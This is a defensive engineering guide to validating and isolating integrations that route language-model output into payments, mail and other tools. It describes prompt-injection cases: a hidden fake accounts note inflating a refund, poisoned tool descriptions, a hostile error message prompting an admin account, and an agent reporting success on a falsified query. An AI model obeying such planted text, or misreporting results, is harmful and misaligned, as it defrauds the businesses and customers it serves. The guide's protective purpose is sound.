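# Isolating and validating macro-style integrations that pass model output to third-party tools

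## How a macro passes model output to other tools, and what can go wrong

A macro-style integration (a macro) is a program that passes a language model's response to one or more tools in a single run, with no check by a person or a model between the steps. The model converts input that ordinary code handles badly, such as a complaint in a customer's own words, into a few values that the program can use to open a ticket, book a courier or pay a bill. Usually a developer has written the steps in advance and the model supplies only the values, though a model can also write the program itself. Many of the tools are third-party tools, meaning services or programs that the macro's builder neither wrote nor controls.

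Macros save a lot of clerical work, but they can also turn text that anyone can send into payments and emails before a person has looked at it.

### One run of the refund macro

A hypothetical online shop handles refund requests this way. Its macro runs on a host, the trusted software that holds the shop's credentials and calls outside services. One run goes as follows.

1. A customer's email arrives, and the host passes its text to the macro.
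2. The macro sends the text to a model, with an instruction to extract the refund request and draft a reply.
3. The macro parses the response, which means turning a string of characters into named fields that code can use.
4. It looks up the order in the shop's order system.
5. It tells the payment service to refund the amount.
6. It sends the reply through a mail service and adds a row to the bookkeeper's spreadsheet.

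Here are two responses that the model might return at step 3.

| Field | From an ordinary email | From a hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| order_id | A1043 | A1043 |
| refund_amount | 42.50 | 4250.00 |
| reply_cc | (empty) | a stranger's address |
| reply_text | apology and confirmation | apology and confirmation |
| reason | kettle arrived cracked | kettle arrived cracked |

The hostile email contains the same complaint as the ordinary one, plus a paragraph in white text on a white background. The paragraph is written to look like a note from the shop's accounts team. It says that the refund on this order is now 4,250 dollars and that the auditor at the following address needs a copy of the reply.

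No step of the macro fails. The response parses, the order exists, the payment goes out, and the new spreadsheet row looks like the others except for the size of the number. This shop's payment service accepts any amount because staff also use it for goodwill payments, but some services would refuse to refund more than the customer paid. The copied reply also reveals to a stranger who the customer is and that an overpayment of 4,207.50 dollars is on its way, which is enough information for a fraudster to call the customer and ask for the difference back.

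A sink is a place where a value takes effect. The refund macro has four sinks: the order system, the payment service, the mail service and the spreadsheet.

### Tool calls, schemas and MCP

A tool call is a model's structured request for software to run a named tool with given arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the usual loop in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the code, the application sends back the result, and the model either answers or returns another call. The model only produces text, and the application acts on it, so a developer could write code to refuse any call before it runs.

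With a macro, the order record goes straight from the order system to the payment step without returning to the model. This removes one chance for a person or system to notice that 4,250 dollars is an unusually high price for a kettle.

Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and ranges that a message may contain. Here, the schema requires refund_amount to be a number and reply_cc to be a list of email addresses. OpenAI offers a strict mode that holds the model's tool calls to the schema, and recommends always using it. Strict mode prevents missing fields and amounts written out in words. It does not protect against the hostile email, because 4250.00 is as valid a number as 42.50 and the stranger's address is well-formed.

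The developer might connect the four services one at a time or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI agents to business tools. An application asks a server for its tools and receives each one's name, plain-language description, input schema and, optionally, output schema. It then calls a tool by name. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* classes an MCP server as a web API, open to any client that can send it a request and subject to the same flaws as other APIs.

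Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires applications to treat a server's annotations, which are its notes on how its tools behave, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that there always be a person able to deny a tool call. The protocol also leaves the user interface to the implementer, so an unattended refund macro can comply with the standard and still lack this safeguard. Servers must validate their inputs and sanitise their outputs, but a shop that connects to somebody else's server generally cannot confirm that it does either.

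### Why the response counts as untrusted input

A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including the developer's instruction, the customer's email, and the results of any earlier tool calls. These parts deserve very different degrees of trust, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the model processes them as a single sequence, even though separators mark where the email begins. Text in the email can therefore imitate the developer's instruction.

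Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in a model's input, often in a document or tool result, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) and most other security papers call it indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the text in content the system will fetch, instead of dealing with the model directly. The hostile email is an example.

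Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine never treats the form's contents as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models may never have such a fix, because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to prefer real instructions, or scan for attacks, but by this account these measures only make a successful attack less likely, without enforcing a boundary between data and instructions.

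Buying a better model would help a shop resist these attacks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models on hostile text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3 per cent and the 15 flagship models at 18.9 per cent. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. In a separate set of paired runs, Gemma 3 12B never gave way to a crude demand but attempted the action in 57 per cent of trials when the demand looked like part of the job, as it does in the false note from the accounts team. These rates count attempts inside a test harness, on one researcher's set of attacks, so they don't show how often real shops lose money. Still, a mailbox open to the public gives an attacker unlimited tries, and sorting customer email in bulk is the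 kind of work for which a business picks a cheap model.

The safer assumption is that whoever can write to the model's context can influence what it returns. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. For the refund macro this means handling refund_amount as if the customer had typed it into a web form. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives nearly the same advice, to treat the model as any other user and validate what it returns before it gets to backend functions. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks.)

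### Four causes of harm

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model malfunction. Ignoring the cause is right for the last step before a payment, where a limit on the amount works equally well against fraud and mistakes. Earlier in the run the cause matters, because many defences work against only one cause.

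**Model errors.** The macro can issue a wrong refund even when nobody attacks the shop. A customer in Lyon writes that she paid "42,50", the model drops the comma, and the macro refunds 4,250 dollars. This is the same amount that the hostile email produced, but a filter for injected instructions would not catch the error because the customer's email contains none.

The white-on-white paragraph is an **injected instruction**. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case that roughly fits the same category. It calls this judgment manipulation, which is content that contains no command but biases the model's assessment, as when a submitted paper praises itself and an automated reviewer scores it higher. If the shop asked its model to decide how much goodwill a complaint deserved, a long and affecting email about a ruined wedding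 could raise the figure without telling the model to do anything. A detector of injected instructions would probably find nothing to flag in that email.

**A malicious or compromised tool** can cause harm even if the model does everything right. Qu and colleagues give the example of an image-generation add-on with hidden code that reads the user's login key and sends it to a remote server. They also cite ClawHavoc, a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and an audit of 42,447 add-ons in which 26.1 per cent had at least one security vulnerability. The audit figure reflects carelessness more than malice, but attackers can exploit those vulnerabilities too. A malicious tool can also influence the model before it is called. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes how a provider can put instructions in a tool's description, which a model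 reads when the tool is first registered. A macro with fixed steps can prevent this because it need not show its model any tool descriptions. The tool still receives the customer's data, though, and whatever it returns may go on to the next tool. When ChatGPT gained plugins in 2023, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner warned in *LLM Platform Security* that arbitrary third parties wrote them and that nobody should trust them implicitly.

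**Some sinks interpret text as commands.** A shell runs the text it receives, a database may execute it, and a browser renders it, so each sink needs its own kind of check. OWASP defines improper output handling as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before other components and systems receive them. Its examples include model output that goes straight into a system shell, an SQL query, or a file path, and output placed in an email template without escaping (converting special characters into harmless ones). Two of the refund macro's less alarming fields are exposed in this way. If reply_text contains HTML, the customer's mail program may render it, and if reason begins with an equals sign, the spreadsheet may treat it as a formula.

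OWASP's list for 2023–24 had a separate entry on insecure plugin design, *LLM07*, which covered plugins that accept free text from a model without type checks and blindly trust other plugins. The 2025 list dropped it. In the 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, prompt injection is first, excessive agency is third, and improper output handling is tenth, down from fifth. That tenth place is little reassurance for someone building a macro, because the ranking covers all applications built on a language model, including chatbots that only display their output on a screen, whereas a macro exists to send output to other tools. Rank is also only a loose guide to frequency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time although recorded incidents are relatively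 few.

### The confused deputy

The macro can draw on the shop's account, which the customer can't do directly. Someone who attacks the macro is trying to use the macro's access, which computer security has called the confused deputy problem since 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

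A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on that person's behalf. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have given the compiler a token for his own output file, but he could not have given it one for the billing file because he did not have one.

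Hardy's deputy was confused about whom it was serving, whereas *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a language model as confused about what its principal intended. The model cannot reliably tell a user's request from instructions in the content it fetched. It also makes the attacker's job easier, because he can write a plausible sentence and the model puts it into the right fields. He does not have to know the format of the payment call, or even that the shop has one. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone can fix them the way one can fix an ordinary deputy.

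That pessimism applies to the model, but the host, not the model, holds the shop's credentials, and the host is ordinary software. It can still use a model that can be confused, as long as it never treats a value in the model's response as permission to act on that value. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of popular software, including LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the particular values in a call are authorised before running it. In a demonstration against a mock merchant, LangChain's normal path accepted a well-formed call that switched the payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic presents this as a documented design choice that leaves the check to whoever builds the integration, and claims no formal vulnerability. The shop therefore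 has no such check unless its own developer writes one.

### Restriction, isolation and validation

When OWASP (2026) announced its new list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advised developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. The controls for a macro fall under three headings.

Restriction limits what a macro may do. The refund macro may only look up orders, pay refunds, send mail and add rows, and its payment credential might allow refunds only up to 200 dollars. Restriction can also remove a choice from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in an argument that the code already has. In its example, the program, rather than the model, supplies the order number for a refund call.

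Isolation limits which files, network addresses, programs and secrets the code can reach as it runs, however badly it behaves. The usual means is a sandbox, an environment that sets such limits. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for nearly every separation in an agent system, including the one between deciding on an action and carrying it out. According to the paper, failure at that boundary begins when a system treats model output as ready to execute. The narrower sense is more useful for a macro because it keeps isolation distinct from validation, and developers build and test the two separately.

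Validation checks whether a value is acceptable in the current context. For example, it might check whether 4,250 dollars is more than the customer paid for order A1043, and whether the address in `reply_cc` is related to the order.

A developer who confuses these questions can work carefully on the wrong one. Even the most secure sandbox would not have stopped the 4,250-dollar refund, because the macro has to reach the payment service. A 200-dollar limit would have stopped it, but would still allow a fraudulent refund of 150 dollars. Checking the amount against the order record catches both if the customer paid 42.50 dollars, but it doesn't help when a compromised spreadsheet add-on starts copying customer records to an outside server, which is an isolation problem. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends that the receiving services also check every request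 themselves. The shop can arrange that for its own order system but not for a payment service run by another company, so its own check on payments has to run in the host before the call is sent.

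## Choosing a fixed macro, separate tool calls or a program written by the model

The shop's developer can automate refunds in three ways. In a fixed macro, the developer writes the steps in advance and the model only fills in values. With separate tool calls, the model outputs one call, reads the result and then outputs the next. With a model-written program, which vendors call code mode or programmatic tool calling, the model writes code for the current email and that code makes all the calls in one run. Separate calls are the usual alternative to a macro, but don't count as one because a model reads each result before the next step.

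### The refund task in each form

All three forms start with a model reading the customer's email.

In the fixed macro, the model only returns its five fields. The developer's code then runs the same steps in the same order every time. A hostile email can change the values in the fields, but it can't add a step, because the macro contains no code for any other step. The developer can also put a condition between any two steps. For example, a check that stops the macro if refund_amount is more than the customer paid takes one line of code and runs every time.

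With separate tool calls, the model requests order A1043 and the host puts the order record into the model's context. The context now contains both the real price, 42.50 dollars, and the 4,250 dollars from the false note, and the model may or may not drop the false figure. The host can check each call as it arrives or hold it for a person to review. But every result adds new text to the context, so an attacker could also plant instructions in the order's delivery notes.

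With a model-written program, the model might respond to the ordinary email with this:

```javascript
const order = await tools.lookup_order({ order_id: "A1043" });
await tools.refund({ order_id: "A1043", amount: 42.50 });
await tools.send_mail({ to: order.email, text: "Sorry about the kettle..." });
await tools.add_row({ order_id: "A1043", amount: 42.50 });
```

The hostile email could change 42.50 to 4250.00 here or add a line, such as a second message to the "auditor". Another run of the same model might write `amount: order.total` in the second line, and the false note would have no effect, but the shop can't know which version it will get. Some designs avoid part of this problem by having the model write the program before it reads any untrusted text. The host can inspect the program before running it and can check each call. Checking the calls is more dependable because the program's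 text often doesn't contain the values that the calls will carry; for example, `order.email` doesn't show where the message will go.

| | Fixed macro | Separate tool calls | Model-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the order of calls | The developer, in advance | The model, one call at a time | The model, before any call runs |
| What the model sees between calls | Nothing | Every result | Nothing until the program ends or fails |
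| Where a check fits | Between any two steps | In the host, before each call | In the host, before the program runs and before each call |
| What a hostile email can change | Values | Values and the choice of calls | Values, the choice of calls and the logic connecting them |

### How tools become functions

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, part of its developer documentation, describes the mechanism. The developer makes a tool callable from code by adding a field to its definition. A run then goes as follows.

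1. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes Python that calls the tools as functions.
2. A sandboxed container runs the code.
3. When the code reaches a tool function, it pauses, and the developer's host receives a tool call with a name and arguments.
4. The host carries out the call and returns the result to the paused code. The result does not enter the model's context.
5. When the code finishes, Claude reads its final output.

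In the third step, the shop would compare 4,250 dollars with the price of the order. It would also have to check at that step that the arguments are well formed, because Anthropic doesn't support strict schemas for tools called from code.

If the host doesn't answer within about four minutes, the paused code gets a timeout error and Claude typically retries the call. Claude could request the same refund twice while waiting for a manager to approve it, so the host needs a way to recognise the repeated request.

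Cloudflare's version is called Code Mode. In *Code Mode*, the 2025 post that introduced it, Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls, because their training data contains huge amounts of real code and only a few contrived tool calls. The software fetches the schema of each connected MCP server and converts it into a TypeScript interface with one function per tool. The model gets a single tool, which runs code in a lightweight sandbox (called an isolate) with no internet access. Each function call goes back to the host, which adds the access token and contacts the server, so the program never has the token and can't leak it.

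According to Cloudflare's *Codemode*, an older documentation page, the first releases left out any tool that needed a person's approval, so a program could not make payments that required it. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a newer design that can wait for approval. When the program reaches a method that requires it, the host records the pending call and stops the run. If the person approves, the host reruns the program from the top and supplies the recorded results of earlier calls so that they aren't repeated. If the person refuses, the run ends but the earlier actions stand. A shop that required approval only for outgoing mail could therefore reject a strange reply after the program had already paid the refund. Cloudflare offers a separate rollback, which reverses only actions for which a developer has written a reversal.

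OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes much the same arrangement in JavaScript. It tells developers to check arguments and permissions on every call, even when the call comes from a program that OpenAI runs.

### Efficiency and task quality

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written programs with separate tool calls, using 10 MCP servers from a public benchmark, including ones for weather, unit conversion, Wikipedia and Reddit. Twenty tasks needed one server, ten needed two and four needed three. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, all now several generations old, attempted every task both ways, and three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

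The programs used fewer tokens and turns than separate calls, and took less time on average, with every model and any number of servers. The token savings grew as tasks involved more servers. Separate calls often took dozens of turns, while most programs finished in a single run. Unusually slow runs were more common with the programs, mainly because the agent spent a long time searching for the right tools.

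Task quality was about the same in most settings, but programs did worse on some of the three-server tasks. They typically failed because the model had planned the sequence of calls wrongly when it wrote the code, for example by leaving out a conditional branch. In the refund task, a missing branch might be "stop if this order has already had a refund". A program has to contain every branch before it starts, whereas an agent making separate calls may recover from such a mistake by changing course after an unexpected result. There were only four three-server tasks, which is too few to say how common the problem is. Separate calls also sometimes did slightly better on open-ended reading, such as summarising Wikipedia articles or Reddit threads.

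Felendler and colleagues' choice of models probably makes the programs look worse than they would today. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models on a 309-item benchmark, and code matched or beat ordinary tool calls for 11 of them. Two of the three exceptions were models that Felendler and colleagues had used. GPT-4o fell from 81.9 per cent correct to 55.0 when it had to write code, and GPT-4.1 fell from 81.9 to 62.1, because they wrote the characters for a line break where the code needed a real one, which crashed the program. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2 to 82.8. However, Patel and colleagues' tools only recorded the arguments they received, so the test measured whether a model makes the right calls, not whether its program could handle the results. It therefore doesn't show that newer models would plan the three-server tasks any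 better.

### Sixteen attack classes and four demonstrations

Felendler and colleagues also listed 16 classes of attack on generated programs, in five groups.

| Stage | Classes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 2 | File names or tool names carry instructions or mislead the model about what a tool does |
| Writing the program | 2 | Hostile text or a hostile error message steers the code that the model writes |
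| Running the program | 3 | Tool output becomes code or part of a command, sometimes in disguised form that activates later |
| Returning results | 3 | False values, malformed structures or forged permissions corrupt later decisions |
| Effects on the system | 6 | The code evaluates hostile input, uses dangerous system modules, steals data, reads files outside its area, exhausts resources or tries to escape |

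The list contains ten methods of attack, followed by six kinds of damage that a successful attack can cause.

The researchers then built a small database server for a door-access system and demonstrated four attacks against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

A planted file had an instruction in its name for the agent to read it before planning. The file contained another instruction, to negate the user's condition. When a user asked who had access to door C, the program returned everyone who didn't, and the agent reported success.

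The connection tool's contradictory description included an instruction to refresh the session immediately after connecting, but refreshing cancelled the connection. The program failed, and the model kept rewriting it with the same mistake in an endless loop.

The program's code was correct, but a tool returned a false value. When the program requested Emma's passkey, the tool returned John's. The program then looked up the doors for that passkey and presented John's doors as Emma's.

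A tool returned a valid result and then raised a hostile error with instructions to create an administrator account with full access. When a program fails, the model reads the error and writes a new version. The new program created the account and granted it access to the doors before running the user's original query.

The attacks used calls that the sandbox allowed, so none of them needed to escape it. In the proposed defence, one model checks file names and tool descriptions for instructions before the agent writes any code. A static check looks for dangerous constructs in the program, which then runs in a container with limits on time and resources. Afterwards, a model compares the results and any error messages with the user's request before the agent reads them. Together, these layers blocked all four attacks in every trial. The researchers did not test them against attackers who knew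 about the defences and could adapt, for instance by writing an error message intended to fool the judging model as well as the agent.

### Whether separate calls resist the same attacks

Felendler and colleagues mark the false passkey and the hostile error message as threats to generated programs only. This is hard to accept for the passkey. An agent making separate calls would also ask for Emma's passkey, receive John's and put it into the same query, because nothing about the string P789012 shows whose it is.

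Tests of false tool results on agents that make their own calls support the same conclusion. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but false results and measured how often the falsehood reached the final answer. The mean rate was 68.0 per cent for web search, 40.1 per cent for summaries from another model and 35.5 per cent for a code-running tool. On search questions that the models had already answered correctly without the tool, they still gave the false answer 56.4 per cent of the time. Some reasoning traces included doubts about the result, or even the right answer, before the model gave the wrong one. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the false answer about half the time.

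*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar weakness when tools broke without any attacker. The study made tools fail in nine ways while four agents worked through 30 multi-step tasks, for 2,100 runs in total. When a tool returned truncated data that looked complete, 38.3 per cent of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750. When a tool denied permission, most agents reported that they couldn't get the data.

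Neither study repeated the passkey attack, but in both, models that read each result did not generally catch false ones. They did catch some absurd values. When Yang and colleagues replaced a search answer with something unrelated, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the adoption rate fell to 12.6 per cent. A model that read the order record might therefore reject a price of 4,250 dollars for a kettle, but it would have no reason to doubt a record that listed 52.50 dollars when the customer had paid 42.50. Instructions to verify tool results also lowered adoption rates in Yang and colleagues' tests. A fixed macro is just as exposed to a false order record, unless the developer has added an independent check.

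Felendler and colleagues argue that an agent making separate calls treats an error as feedback and never as something to execute. But the agent still reads the error and can still call the tool that creates accounts. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) found that 949 of 3,001 error messages in 150 widely used MCP servers included instructions on what to do next, so an instruction in an error wouldn't seem unusual to a model. It also cites earlier work in which agents carried out instructions that attackers had put in tool output. Separate calls probably don't prevent this attack, but they slow it down because the forbidden calls reach the host one at a time. A rewritten program can create the account, open the doors and answer the question in one run. A host that checks every call can refuse to create the account whether the request comes from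 a separate call or a program.

A fixed macro largely avoids the error-message attack, as long as the developer doesn't send error text back to a model.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) directly compared the two agent designs under prompt injection. Rai planted instructions in tool results across 108 runs per design. The attacks succeeded in 14.8 per cent of runs with separate calls and 9.3 per cent with generated programs, a difference that could be due to chance. The pilot is weak evidence because it used one model and six tasks, and Rai wrote the attacks himself, but it gives no sign that generated programs are much easier to hijack.

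### When many tools become one

Code mode also weakens security by making permissions less specific, which is easy to overlook because no attacker is involved. An application that connects to four separate tools can let the model look up orders freely but ask a person before each refund. If the application connects to only one tool, which runs code, its permission settings apply to everything that tool does.

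Dunkel (2026), who built such a system, describes this loss in *DADL*. DADL is a file format for describing a web service's operations, and a shared runtime reads the files and makes the calls. The model has two tools, "search" and "execute". For a public collection of 1,833 tools, this reduces the text that tells the model what is available from about 142,000 tokens to about 1,000. However, client software outside the runtime can no longer set permissions or show approval prompts for individual tools. Logs and approval screens also need changes to show the underlying calls instead of a series of "execute" entries.

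Dunkel's runtime checks permissions inside the program. Each operation can carry a label such as read, write, admin or dangerous, and the runtime compares that label with the caller's role before each underlying call. Declaring a program read-only doesn't bypass this, because any dangerous call inside it is still checked separately. However, the check relies on someone having labelled the operations correctly, and it ignores the values passed to them, so a refund labelled "write" passes whether the amount is $42.50 or $4,250.

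DADL also has composite tools, which are fixed macros by another name: short JavaScript functions that a person writes once to combine several operations. The runtime restricts them in these ways:

- They can't reach files or the network except through the listed operations.
- They can't turn text into code and run it.
- They stop after 30 seconds by default and 120 seconds at most.
- They can make only a limited number of underlying calls, and the runtime logs each one under the composite's name.

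Any file with a composite tool carries a flag so reviewers know to read it as code. Model-written programs face the same kinds of restriction. Dunkel calls these restrictions engineering measures, claims no security proof, and says it is an open question how well the sandbox withstands hostile code. The limits would prevent the refund macro from making payments in a runaway loop, but would not prevent an individual incorrect payment.

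### What each form costs

In November 2026, Rai also ran the most detailed comparison of cost and speed so far, testing three open-weight models on 119 tasks on 12 simulated servers with 42 tools. The table compares separate calls with code mode.

| Model | Success, separate calls | Success, code mode | Tokens per task, separate calls | Tokens per task, code mode | Median seconds, separate calls | Median seconds, code mode |
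|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Code mode reduced token use by 70 to 90 per cent. It was faster for two of the models and slower for Gemma, which also had a few runaway runs, one lasting 890 seconds. Gemma's small gain in success could be due to chance.

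These results depend on descriptions that Rai had written of what each tool returns, such as the names and types of the fields. Without them, Gemma's success rate in code mode fell to 66.4 per cent and Nemotron's to 16.0 per cent, both well below their rates with separate calls. Qwen's hardly changed. The program has to handle results that aren't shown to the model, so the model needs a description of their structure to write it. MCP leaves the output schema optional, so a shop that uses third-party servers may not get one.

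Code mode's advantage grows with the number of tools. In a ten-task test with Qwen, separate calls used about 148,000 tokens per task with 200 tools available, against about 7,800 for code mode. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fitted in the model's context and separate calls failed every time, while code mode succeeded on nine out of ten tasks. All of Rai's tools were simulated and returned results instantly. He expects programs to have a larger advantage with real tools, which take time to respond.

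The refund task has four tools and short results, so it would gain little from programmatic calling. In Anthropic's own measurements, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by roughly 38 per cent on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark covering airlines, retail and telecoms, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, it left scores unchanged and raised the cost by roughly 8 per cent. Starting a container and writing a script add a fixed overhead that outweighs the savings from a handful of small calls.

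A fixed macro is likely to be cheaper than either, because the model only has to read the email and draft the reply. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on turning agents' past work into fixed workflows, puts token use at 10,000 to 50,000 for tasks that agents run, 1,000 to 5,000 for structured workflows that call a model only to interpret or classify something, and zero for pure code. The refund macro is a structured workflow. Its main cost is the developer's time, which the shop pays for once.

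### A rule for choosing

A task that stays the same from week to week and does real damage when it goes wrong should have a fixed macro. Refunds meet both conditions. In the refund macro, the model interprets the customer's wording before the code handles the money. This answers the usual objection that fixed code can't cope with the ways people phrase things. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) expects a plain script to break on the first unfamiliar paraphrase. The macro should stop and pass to staff any email that still doesn't fit, such as one from a customer who wants half the order exchanged and the rest as store credit.

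Generated programs are for work whose steps nobody can list in advance. *Compiled AI* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, reserving agents for open-ended tasks whose workflow has to be discovered as it runs. The shop's bookkeeper might ask which suppliers' products led to the most refunds last quarter, and whether the complaints mention the same fault. Answering could take hundreds of lookups and some filtering, which a program handles well. The shop can give the program read-only tools so that it can't make payments, although a wrong answer would still mislead the bookkeeper.

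Separate calls are better when each result needs fresh judgement, or when a person has to approve an unusual action. OpenAI recommends them by default for anything that writes data or needs approval, to keep "a clear authorization boundary", but it compares them only with programs written by the model. For a routine refund, a fixed macro with a check before the payment enforces that boundary more strictly, because no model chooses whether the payment step runs.

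A job can also move from one form to another. If the bookkeeper asks the same question every month, the developer can review the program that answered it and save it for reuse. Cloudflare supports this and calls the saved programs snippets. Only the application can save a snippet, so the model can't save its own code for reuse. The software will save a program even if its run failed, so the developer has to confirm that the run succeeded.

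## Finding tools that are safe alone but dangerous together

Whichever form the developer chooses, reviewing the tools one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an MCP server with two tools. One runs shell commands but blocks any that contain a dangerous string such as `rm`, which deletes files. The other writes text to a file. An attacker can use the second tool to write a script containing `rm`, then run it with the first. The command contains only the script's name, so it passes the check and the script deletes the files.

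A reviewer could reasonably approve both tools, since writing a file does no harm until something runs it. Together they form a tool chain, a sequence in which one tool uses what an earlier one produced or changed.

Two of MCP's official reference servers had a similar problem. One works with Git, a program that keeps the history of a folder's files, and would turn any folder it could reach into a Git repository. The other reads and writes files. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, explains that the two together let an attacker run code on a user's machine through prompt injection. In June 2025, Cyata reported only the Git server's flaws, and that report was rated merely informative. A second report in July added another flaw and the combination with file writing. Anthropic then reopened the case and accepted it in September.

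### Why reading the code does not reveal the chain

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, often by building a call graph, a diagram of which functions call which others. Zha and colleagues point out that a call graph has no line between the file-writing tool and the command-running tool, because neither calls the other. A user or a model decides at run time to use one after the other, and that decision isn't in the source code. The script also passes between the tools through the disk, so an analysis that follows function arguments won't detect it. Other chains pass data through browser sessions, shared databases or the model's context.

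A fixed macro is easier to review because the developer wrote the sequence of calls. But its code doesn't show who typed the delivery notes in an order record, or which program will later read the spreadsheet. When the model makes separate calls or writes the program itself, the reviewer doesn't know the sequence in advance either. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, warns that such a system may use any combination of its tools.

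Often nobody is responsible for the combination of tools. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, retell a case in which an agent fetched a web page through one server, obeyed a hidden instruction to read a local file through a second, and sent the file out through the first. Both servers worked normally, but neither handled the whole sequence, so neither maintainer could have enforced a rule against it. The researchers modelled five agent protocols and found 30 failures that appeared only when components were combined. None of the protocols specified who should prevent them, so the job falls to whoever connects the tools.

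### Drawing the map

The developer can look for these chains with a map of the integration.

1. List each tool's inputs, outputs, side effects and credentials. A side effect is anything the tool changes, such as a file or an account balance.
2. Mark where untrusted text enters, which tools return private data and which could do harm.
3. For every ordered pair of tools, draw an arrow from A to B if anything that A returns or changes could reach B.
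4. Start at each harmful sink and follow the arrows backwards, looking for untrusted input.
5. Write down any check that already protects each path.

Some arrows are easy to miss. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) separates direct dependencies, where one tool's output becomes another's argument, from indirect ones, where the first tool writes data to a file, database or cache that the second reads. Zha and colleagues also draw an arrow when one tool merely makes it possible to use another. In one of their cases, an agent opened an attacker's web page and clicked its file-selection button, which allowed the browser's upload tool to send the attacker a private file. The vendor at first called this outside the project's security scope, but patched the upload tool about two weeks later.

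For the refund macro, the list might look like this:

| Tool | Inputs | Outputs | Side effects | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Order number | Product, price, customer's email and home address, delivery notes | None | Read access to the order system |
| Payment | Order number, amount | Reference number | Moves money | Payment key |
| Mail | Recipient, copy address, text | Delivery status | Sends text outside the shop | Mail account |
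| Spreadsheet | Order number, product, amount, reason, payment reference | Row number | Adds a row that staff open later | Edit access to the sheet |

Four tools make 12 ordered pairs, and five of them get an arrow. The order lookup gives the mail tool an address and the spreadsheet a product name. It also enables the payment, which goes ahead only if the order exists. The payment gives the spreadsheet a reference number and enables the mail, because the macro sends its reply only after paying. The other seven pairs get no arrow, because the macro never uses what the mail tool and spreadsheet return, and the payment comes after the lookup.

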